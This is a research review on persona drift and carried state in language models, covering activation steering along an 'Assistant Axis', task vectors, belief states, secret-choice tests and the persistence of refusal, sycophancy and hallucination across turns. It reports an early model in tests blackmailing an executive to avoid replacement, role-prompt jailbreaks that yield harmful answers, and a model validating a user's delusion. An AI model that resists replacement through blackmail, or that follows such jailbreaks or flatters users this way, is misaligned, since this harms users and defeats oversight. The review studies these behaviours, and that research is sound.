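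With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles and five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded the answers that did not play the role. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, keeping full and partial performances apart. The result for a role $r$ is its role vector, $\bar h_r$. They did the same for answers given with a neutral system prompt or none at all, which produced $\bar h_{\text{default}}$. With $R$ fully played roles, the axis is

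$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Any two averages can be subtracted to give an axis, so this calculation alone does not show that the axis matters to the model. Lu and colleagues found better evidence with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. They applied it to the role vectors, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professional roles such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant, placed on this direction afterward, lay within 3% of the professional end. It lay closer to the middle on the other main directions. The largest difference between the characters these models can play thus seems to be how much they resemble an assistant.

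The leading direction and the Assistant Axis were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means they point the same way). But in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model, the leading direction did not pick out the assistant, so the researchers recommend subtracting the averages instead.

Much of this structure exists before post-training. When the researchers ran Gemma's role-play transcripts through its pretrained base model, the leading direction was nearly the same. When they steered two pretrained models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. These results support Marks and colleagues' account of post-training.

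Steering away from the assistant end, which had turned Qwen into Alex Carter, made all three chat models more likely to take on the character in the system prompt. Qwen mostly took on human identities, Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones, and Llama took on both about equally. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma speak in a theatrical, mystical style. Gemma, playing a judge, introduced itself as "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

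The researchers also steered the models towards the assistant end, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that casts the model as someone likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received the questions alone. Steering significantly reduced the harmful answers, usually without causing an outright refusal. As an eco-extremist, for example, Llama recommended boycotts instead of the vandalism and cyberattacks it had suggested without steering.

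### Which conversations move the default assistant

To study drift, Lu and colleagues gave the three models no system prompt and had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 play the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They then averaged the projection onto the Assistant Axis at each turn.

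In coding and writing conversations, the replies generally stayed in the default assistant's range. They moved well away from it when users talked about emotional problems or about whether AI systems are aware of themselves. All three models drifted this way, whichever model played the user, but Gemma also drifted in writing conversations, and Llama drifted most in philosophy. The stability in coding may not last, since *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions.

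The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Replies stayed close to the default after technical questions, how-to questions, and requests for edits or limited tasks. They moved away from it when users pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular authorial voice, or revealed emotional distress. One simulated user, for instance, asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out.

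The content of the conversation may explain this drift, and might also explain why assigned personas fade. Fading attention to a system prompt cannot explain the drift, because these models had no system prompt. In one case study, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen's replies further from the assistant end, while ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved them back. After several ordinary questions, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. This is a single conversation, but it is consistent with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that personas fade faster when users ask for everyday help.

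### What the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues used regression to predict each reply's position on the axis, $p_t$, and its change from the previous reply, $p_t-p_{t-1}$, from the user message just before it. They converted each of about 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The messages explained 53–77% of the variance in position but only about 10% of the variance in the change.

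These figures seem to be evidence against the model carrying a mode forward from turn to turn. If each message moved the model a certain distance from its previous position, the message should predict the change well. However, a user in distress at turn ten was probably also in distress at turns eight and nine, so the latest message also contains information about the earlier ones.

Two invented models show how much this matters. Let $g_t$ be the pull of the user's message at turn $t$. In one model, the position depends only on the latest message and some random noise, $p_t=g_t+\varepsilon_t$. In the other, 80% of the previous position carries over:

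$$p_t=0.8\,p_{t-1}+0.2\,g_t$$

To compare the two models, suppose that noise makes up 35% of the variance in position in the model without carryover, and that measurement error makes up 2.5% of the total variance in the model with carryover. The results then depend on how strongly the pulls of consecutive messages correlate.

| Invented model | Correlation between consecutive messages | Variance in position explained | Variance in change explained |
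|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 0.56 | 65% | 10% |
| 80% carried over | 0.90 | 73% | 10% |

Both models reproduce the published pattern, although in one the previous position has no effect on the next, and in the other it mostly carries over. The regression shows that a monitor can estimate a reply's position from the user's message alone, but it can't show how much the model's previous position contributes. To measure that, researchers have to give the model the same message after different conversation histories.

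### Distance from the default and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used a similar design to study harm. They combined the system prompts for the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then paired every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, as the second turn. Harmful second replies were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39–0.52 between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful second replies.

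Every opening led to the same 440 questions, so the differences in harm must come from the earlier text. This meets the test for a mode. It doesn't show that the model carried its position forward, because the role prompt stayed in the context and the model could have drawn on it again at the second turn.

The correlation is also moderate. Squaring it shows that the first reply's position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harm between openings. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Openings that left the model near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while a distant position made harm more likely but not certain.

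Harm can also develop without a role prompt. In one case study, a user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but its replies moved away from the assistant end of the axis as the user persisted. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". The researchers replayed the same user messages with activation capping, which stops the projection onto the axis from falling below a set level, and Qwen encouraged healthier behaviour. This suggests that the model's position on the axis contributed to the harm in this case.

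### Simulated users and the limits of one axis

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones. Lu and colleagues instructed their simulated users to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which could have pushed the conversations towards extremes. People read all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, and results were similar across the three models used to simulate users. The researchers still recommend repeating the experiment with human users.

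Simulated users can also drift out of their role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations matched a direction for the user's role in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The match weakened as the conversations went on. The assistant's side followed a recorded script, so drift on that side couldn't have caused the change. When two models talk freely, each one's drift can affect the other, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) treats persona drift as related to the patterns that models settle into when they talk to each other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this mutual influence by writing or sampling the user's messages in advance, but their users could not react to what the model wrote.

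*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of real users of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1's replies changed over four weeks in ways that measurable changes in users' behaviour did not explain. Users might still have changed how much they disclosed in ways the study couldn't detect. The study also compared one week with another, so it provides little evidence about drift within a single conversation.

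A projection onto one axis also leaves out much of the variation in a model's activations. In ordinary chats, even all the directions that distinguish the roles together accounted for only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in the three models' activations. The rest probably reflects things like content and syntax. Lu and colleagues doubt that a straight line can capture everything about the assistant persona. They also tested no frontier or reasoning models, so the axis may look different in the systems most people now use.

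A low projection can also occur when the model is doing what an assistant should. For example, a user's request for a rougher, more ironic draft will move the reply away from the assistant end. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale but does not treat it as the definitive boundary between assistant and persona. It found that internal features that steer a model towards storytelling also move it along this scale, and suggests that role-play and storytelling may rely partly on the same mechanisms. Some apparent drift on the axis may therefore be the default assistant telling a story.

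## What carries a mode from one turn to the next

Earlier turns clearly affect later ones, but the drift experiments do not show how. The models' design narrows the possibilities, because the attention keys and values depend only on the tokens. An unmodified model therefore has no memory of a conversation beyond its text, even if it wrote the earlier replies itself.

A model could still compute a compact record of a mode from the text and use it later. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Attention at any layer can read only what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A record updated at every token would have to move up a layer each time, and it would soon reach the top, where no later token could read it. A later token can read directly from any earlier position, so a transformer could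 store a mode once and look it up many turns later, but it could not keep revising the record step by step through a long conversation. Models with recurrent layers don't have this limit, though they too compute their state from the tokens.

### Text that the user or the model cannot see

A user may not see the system prompt, or the notes from earlier conversations that a memory feature has inserted, so a mode can seem to have no cause. The model still reads this text at every turn, so the argument holds.

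Hidden reasoning is different because chat software often deletes it before the next turn, so the model can no longer read it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a model has to keep a secret. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". A model that reads only the public transcript has the same input whichever word it chose, so its probability of saying yes is also the same. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a model can't guarantee answers that match a fixed word while the transcript leaves the word open.

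The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word given the same transcript. It wouldn't apply to a model that always derived "cat" from the player's opening message, because that model could work out the same word again at every turn. The proof rules out only a free choice that leaves no trace in the text, so it doesn't apply to a mode, which does leave a trace.

The researchers tested four open models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. After four turns of Hangman, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives. The models passed in 2–12% of games when the software deleted their reasoning between turns, and in 82–98% when the reasoning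 stayed in the context. Short private notes, which the model rewrote at each turn, worked about as well, with models passing in 76–100% of games. Four existing memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the public conversation did not help.

Steering at an earlier turn is an exception to the argument from architecture. If researchers steer a model during one reply and then stop, the keys and values from that reply stay in the cache, and the model reads them when it writes the next reply. These keys and values differ from those the model would compute from the same words without steering. The difference lasts only until the system recomputes the keys and values from the text. After that, the steering has an effect only through the words it led the model to write.

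### A task in compact form

A model can condense a task into a single list of activations. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues gave models several worked examples of a task and copied the activations at a middle layer from the last token before the answer. When they pasted these activations, which they called a task vector, into a prompt with a question but no examples, the model could still perform the task. In 2024, Todd and colleagues described a similar "function vector", which combines the effects of several attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens.

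A task vector resembles the compact record that the carried-state reading requires, so it matters when the vector forms and how long it lasts. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated this in three sizes of Gemma 3 in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. Their prompts used "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, for tasks such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. Activations from the colon just before an answer restored the task when transferred to a prompt without examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, they worked better when the original prompt had contained more examples. Activations from the other labels and line breaks had almost no effect on most tasks, however many examples came before them.

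Yet a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at all of these positions. Some information about the task persists throughout the context, but mostly in a form that doesn't make the model perform the task. Even the usable form often doesn't last. When a prompt called for different tasks on successive words, the vector from before the first answer supported only the first task. Li and colleagues found that the later tasks relied partly on activations at the commas before their own answers. They advise people who prompt or steer a model not to assume that it has a stable, continuous task state.

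The model seems to rebuild the usable form of a task for each answer rather than rely on a record it made once. However, Li and colleagues mostly copied activations from one token at one layer, so they could have missed a record spread over several tokens or layers. This may have happened with two counting tasks. The models improved at them with more examples, but the copied vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy.

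The main conjecture of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is that a task vector is a linear combination (roughly, a weighted sum) of the examples in the context. If so, the vector summarizes those examples, and the model can produce it again whenever they are present.

### A running estimate of a hidden state

The worked examples in a prompt all concern the same task, but a conversation changes, so a good predictor has to track the conversation's current state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this kind of tracking with hidden Markov processes, the kind of random process that Xie and colleagues assumed in their proof. One of their example processes repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 0 can't be sure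 whether it is the fixed 0 or a random one, although the fixed 0 is twice as likely. If the next token is a 1, the observer knows that the first was the fixed 0, because a 0 always follows a random token.

The observer's estimate is a list of probabilities $\eta$, one for each hidden state, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. After a new token $x$, it becomes

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

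The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by $\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief state contains more information than a prediction of the next token. Before seeing anything, the observer in the example thinks a 0 and a 1 are equally likely. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer again thinks so, but now knows exactly where the process is in its cycle.

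Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes and found that a linear map could recover the belief state from the activations. One process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations closely matched those between the true belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but not those between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The models had evidently learned to track the hidden state even where this didn't change the next-token prediction.

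In these experiments the hidden process generated the entire language, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises the objection that models might not do the same with natural text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this objection in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* by prompting six ordinary open models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The text was still artificial, but the models had not been trained on it. After the models' predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83–0.99.

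Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations at the last ten letters to represent the belief state from a different sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's prediction moved towards the one that the other sequence implied. Injecting a random belief state had no such effect. The result meets one requirement of the carried-state reading, that changing the record should change behaviour while the text stays fixed. But the edit affected the prediction of the next letter, and it's unresolved whether the extra information in a belief state also influences later predictions. When they edited early layers in the Qwen and Llama models, later layers appeared to erase the change and restore the original prediction, presumably from information that the edit had left intact.

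A model doesn't have to carry a belief state from token to token, because combining the matrices for the whole history at once gives exactly the same answer as applying the update rule at each token. Finding a belief state in the activations therefore doesn't reveal how the model computed it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds the belief state by moving information between positions. A transformer would soon run out of layers if it updated the belief state step by step, so this account suits it better.

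### Tests of an unspoken choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models, the newest of them from April 2025, could think of a number and stick to it without writing it down. Each conversation began with a request to think of a number from 1 to 10 and an acknowledgement that the model had done so. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten. If a model has settled on one number and answers honestly, the probabilities of a yes must add up to 1:

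$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid i)=1$$

If a model had really chosen a number, the total would have been 1 every time. It was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which almost always said no. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close, at 1.085, but more than half of this came from the number 7. Its total also rose to 2.18 with only three numbers to choose from, and fell to almost zero with 40. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models answer according to how plausible each guess seems.

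In another experiment, the models had to think of four numbers and then duplicate, move and remove some of them, as in a magician's routine. Whatever the starting numbers, the last one left should match one that the model had set aside earlier. Models that answered without reasoning succeeded in at most 26% of 150 attempts. Five reasoning models succeeded in 36–100%, and DeepSeek-R1 never failed. A reasoning model can succeed without remembering any earlier choice, because any starting numbers work and it can invent them and go through the whole routine when the final question arrives.

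Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5% of 200 games. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions on average and never reached the end. The researchers think the models failed mainly because they had no stable choice of object. But in a control experiment that named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures must therefore have had some other cause, such as errors in comparing objects.

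In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's unspoken choice more closely, using a version of the 20-questions game that Shanahan and colleagues had offered as an illustration. One model secretly picked from ten numbers or ten named things, and another asked it yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the first model in the copy what it had picked, and then discarded the copy.

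In the number game, models changed their number on 17–100% of turns, depending on the model, and at least once in nearly every game. Random sampling can't explain most of these changes, because the researchers had turned it off for most of the models. GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its public answers, which fits Shanahan and colleagues' description of the game.

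Training can make a model's secret choice more stable. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B to stay close to the probabilities it gave at the first check, and its choice then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%. Its public answers still contained a contradiction in every game. Fine-tuning gave the model no new place to store a secret, so it presumably learned to derive the same choice from the text more often.

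A model can have strong modes and still fail to keep a secret number consistent. If the transcript shows only that the model has picked one of ten numbers, all ten fit, so a model that infers its answer from the transcript can change its number from one question to the next. Fifty replies in a pirate's voice constrain the next reply much more, so the same kind of inference can keep the pirate in character. Secret-number tests are still only weak evidence against a carried mode, because a model might store a record of a persona that is obvious from the text even if it does not store a number that the text never mentions.

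### Emotion without a lasting mood

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting state in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. These directions affect behaviour. In tests where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time. Steering it towards "desperate" increased the rate, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it.

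These directions tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the text at hand, whereas a lasting mood should have kept some of them active throughout. On the user's message they mostly reflected the user's apparent emotion, and at the colon that opens the assistant's turn they reflected the emotion of the reply to come. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which these two emotions should differ, for example one from a user who was cheerful about a risky investment. The readings at the two points barely correlated ($r=0.11$). The reading at the colon predicted the emotion in the reply better ($r=0.87$) than the reading at the end of the user's message did ($r=0.59$). Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that when Claude writes a story, the directions follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's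 own at the end.

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotion. They generated dialogues in which an introduction gave a speaker one of 15 emotions, and varied whether the speaker showed it. With 15 emotions, a random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker did | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
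| Discussed a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

These figures suggest a state that persists even when the speaker doesn't express it. But when Sofroniew and colleagues ran the classifier on a large set of ordinary documents, its readings were very weak, and the passages that scored highest had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

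They don't rule out a lasting state. It could be nonlinear, in which case their methods would miss it, or it could be implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention could recall it when needed. Two of their other observations look like this kind of recall. When a text gave two people different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. In another test, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party. The difference in the "happy" direction between the two versions was mostly small while the model processed the description of the party, but became large where the reply was about to begin.

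### Separating the words from the stored activations

Most of this evidence favours fresh inference. Task vectors and emotion directions become active where the model needs them and fade in between, and models often fail to keep a choice that the text doesn't determine. Lampinen and colleagues' finding that replayed scripts shift a model's representations is consistent with this. Lu and colleagues' regression on the Assistant Axis fits either reading. Copying cannot explain task vectors, because the pasted activations produce correct answers in a prompt that has no earlier answers to copy. Copying may still explain why a model repeats a layout or a turn of phrase.

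But even fresh inference relies on earlier keys and values, which the model can't revise. If a user makes a remark that seems hostile and then explains that it was a joke, the keys and values for the remark may still reflect the hostile interpretation. This would be a limited kind of carried state, and it would be hard to detect because recomputing the keys and values from the same text would reproduce it exactly.

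Researchers could use steering to separate the effect of the stored activations from the effect of the words. They could steer a model into a persona for one reply, replace either the reply's words or its keys and values, and then ask an unrelated question with the steering off.

| Words of the earlier reply | Its keys and values | Next reply if stored activations carry the mode | Next reply if only the words matter |
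|---|---|---|---|
| In persona | Computed with steering | In persona | In persona |
| In persona | Recomputed without steering | Weaker persona | In persona |
| Neutral | Computed with steering | In persona | Default assistant |
| Neutral | Computed without steering | Default assistant | Default assistant |

The most informative case is a neutral reply with steered keys and values. The researchers would steer the model while it processed plain text, such as a list of train times, so that the transcript contained no sign of the persona. If the next reply were still in character, only the stored activations could have caused it.

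That result would show that a model can pick up a persona from stored activations, but steering might leave a much stronger trace than an ordinary conversation. A version without steering would place the same neutral reply at the end of two conversations, only one of which was in persona. The researchers would keep that reply's keys and values but block the model's attention to everything before it, as Dokme and Heck did with a stated value. The model would then have access to the same words in both cases, so any difference in its next reply would have to come from information about the earlier conversation stored in the neutral reply's keys and values. An agent that loses its system prompt partway through a task is a less controlled version of this test, because its earlier replies usually stay in the context and show how it was behaving.

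## How strongly one turn's behaviour predicts the next

Researchers can measure how strongly a mode persists without knowing what makes it persist. They label each reply by whether it shows a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and compare how often the behaviour appears after replies that showed it with how often it appears after replies that didn't. It is harder to show that the earlier reply caused the behaviour in the later one, because similar questions can also produce similar replies.

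### Conversations as two-state chains

Simhi and colleagues measured how refusal, sycophancy (giving in to the user's view) and hallucination persist. They counted any wrong answer to a factual question as hallucination. They used two sets of questions for each behaviour and three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each question set, ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before. Every conversation opened with a scripted example, which in the refusal sets was a request followed by "I refuse to answer that question."

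The researchers labelled the replies mostly by searching for key phrases. A manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong. They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For refusal, the two states are refusing ($R$) and not refusing ($N$), and a matrix gives the probability of moving between them:

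$$T=\begin{bmatrix}P(R\mid R) & P(N\mid R)\\ P(R\mid N) & P(N\mid N)\end{bmatrix}$$

The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, $P(R\mid R)+P(N\mid N)$. If the previous reply makes no difference, the two rows are identical and the trace is 1. Because $P(N\mid N)=1-P(R\mid N)$, the trace can also be written as

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T)=1+P(R\mid R)-P(R\mid N)$$

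The amount above 1 is therefore the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after any other reply.

The trace averaged 1.31 across the three models and six question sets. It was highest for the two refusal sets, at 1.57 and 1.59, and lowest for the two hallucination sets, at 1.12 and 1.13. The two sycophancy sets gave 1.33 and 1.14. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the traces for sycophancy and hallucination ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. The researchers did not measure refusal in these two models because the companies' own filters could have interfered.

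A state in this chain is only a label for visible behaviour, so a trace above 1 is compatible with all three interpretations of what a mode is.

### How quickly the influence of one refusal fades

SORRY-Bench, one of the two refusal sets, tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. On average, the three models refused again after a refusal with probability 0.90, and after a reply that was not a refusal they again did not refuse with probability 0.67. In the long run, a chain must enter and leave the refusing state equally often. If $\pi$ is the long-run share of refusals, then

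$$0.10\,\pi=0.33\,(1-\pi),\qquad \pi=\frac{0.33}{0.43}\approx 0.77$$

This is close to the 73% of replies that Simhi and colleagues labelled as refusals. The chain also predicts that a run of refusals lasts 10 turns on average. If each reply had a 77% chance of being a refusal regardless of the previous reply, the average run would last just over four turns.

The effect of a single reply is multiplied by $1.57-1=0.57$ at each turn. One turn after a refusal, the chance of a refusal is 90%, compared with 33% after a different reply. After two turns the chances are 84% and 52%, and after five they are 78% and 72%. The gap falls from 57 percentage points after one turn to $0.57^5$, or about 6 points, after five.

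### Similar questions or real carryover

Since each question resembled the one before, the models might have produced these figures without being influenced by their earlier replies. In the following invented example, earlier replies have no effect at all. Three quarters of the conversations contain only requests that the model refuses 95% of the time, and the rest contain only requests that it refuses 20% of the time. The chance that a refusal follows a refusal is then

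$$P(R\mid R)=\frac{0.75\times0.95^2+0.25\times0.20^2}{0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.20}\approx0.90$$

After a refusal, the conversation is probably one with mostly unacceptable requests, so the next reply will probably be a refusal too. By the same reasoning, $P(N\mid N)$ is 0.68. The trace is 1.58, almost the same as for SORRY-Bench. In this example, though, the gap does not fade after five turns, because the kind of request never changes.

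Simhi and colleagues also looked further back than one turn, comparing the chance of a behaviour after $k$ consecutive occurrences with its chance when only the earliest of those $k$ replies did not show it. The difference was largest for $k=1$ and much smaller, but still positive, for $k=2$ and $k=3$, which they interpret as evidence that earlier turns also have some influence. But the invented example produces the same pattern, with differences of 58, 39 and 14 points, so this analysis can't distinguish carryover from the effect of similar questions. It does imply that the simple chain is incomplete, because a first-order chain would give differences of zero for $k=2$ and $k=3$.

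Shuffling the questions is a better test. It reduced the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06, and the two refusal traces to 1.09 and 1.04. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. However, the traces would also have fallen if most of the persistence had come from the similarity of neighbouring questions. The team's experiments with alternating topics have the same ambiguity, because they also change how similar neighbouring questions are.

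In their most direct test, the researchers compared replies to the same question when the previous reply differed. They tested only Llama, with a pool of 200 questions. The last column of the table adds the two stay probabilities from that test.

| Behaviour and question set | Trace, similar questions in sequence | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
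| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

With the question held fixed, a refusal is about 5–17 percentage points more likely after another refusal, compared with 57–59 points in the main results. Even these smaller figures may be slightly too high if they pool many questions, because the more objectionable questions will more often have followed a refusal. But neighbouring questions in a pool of only 200 are probably less alike, which could weaken any carryover that depends on the topic.

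Another result suggests that the question matters more than the history. When the same SORRY-Bench request appeared in several conversations, Llama refused in some and not in others only about 10% of the time. The figure was 33% for the sycophancy set in which the user was right but unsure. Carryover therefore seems real but modest, and for some kinds of sycophancy it seems stronger relative to refusal than the main results suggest. Researchers could measure it properly by writing the previous reply once as a refusal and once as a helpful answer, and keeping everything else the same.

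### The angle between two behaviours

Simhi and colleagues based their idea of a "geometric trap" on the angle between two averages of a model's activations, one taken at the first token of replies that showed a behaviour and the other at the first token of replies that did not. In Llama, the angle was 67° for refusal on SORRY-Bench but only 11–13° for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78).

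They suggest that a wide angle makes it harder for a model to switch behaviours. But when they shuffled the questions, the angles barely changed while the traces for refusal fell almost to 1, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in one behaviour. The angle may simply reflect how differently the replies begin, since a refusal often opens with an apology, whereas right and wrong answers to a trivia question tend to start the same way.

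When a model switched behaviour, its activations rotated on average by only 77% of the angle between the average activations for the two behaviours. The activations may have kept a trace of the previous state. Models may also switch mostly on borderline questions, whose activations lie between the two averages anyway.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments that alter the earlier replies avoid the problem of similar questions. Li and colleagues replaced assistants' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", which raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149, so that model evidently benefited from its own earlier work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these results might have changed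 on any rerun, since even the largest effects of replacing a single reply did not always recur.

The effect of replacing one reply was almost unrelated to how far that reply was from the final message (a correlation of −0.005), whereas the effect in the refusal example faded steadily. A plausible reason is that a false assumption written at turn two is still there to read at turn ten, and the final answer may depend on it just as much.

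In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers judged each addition against the model's previous total, so that one mistake would not automatically make every later answer wrong.

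A model that is right 99% of the time on every turn has about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns because its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline.

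To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and varied the share that were wrong. If the history contains no errors, any fall in accuracy by turn 100 must come from length or something else unrelated to errors. With such a history, accuracy fell in the smaller models, but very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in all of these models, including the very large ones, and a higher share of errors lowered it further.

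Copying wording or layout can't easily explain this, because right and wrong totals have the same format and the next total is usually a new number. The fresh-inference reading explains it better, because a transcript full of mistakes is evidence that the speaker makes mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare the effect to drift towards an error-prone personality.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Another possible reason is that the software removed the models' earlier reasoning from the transcript, and their new reasoning did not refer to previous answers. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step were still affected, so written reasoning alone was not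 enough to prevent the effect.

Some kinds of error in the context still affect reasoning models, however. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before producing their own. On ten competition problems from 2024, one wrong solution reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 41.3% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest models were much less affected. Across four sets of competition problems, one wrong solution reduced accuracy by at most about 6 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

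Most open models still did worse when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. Cheng and colleagues examined how the wrong solution influenced the models using the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers produced without seeing it. This supports the copying explanation, at least for sequences of steps. It also suggests why Qwen3 resisted errors in the running total but not here. A model can work out a total without consulting its previous answers, but it has to read a proposed solution to check it.

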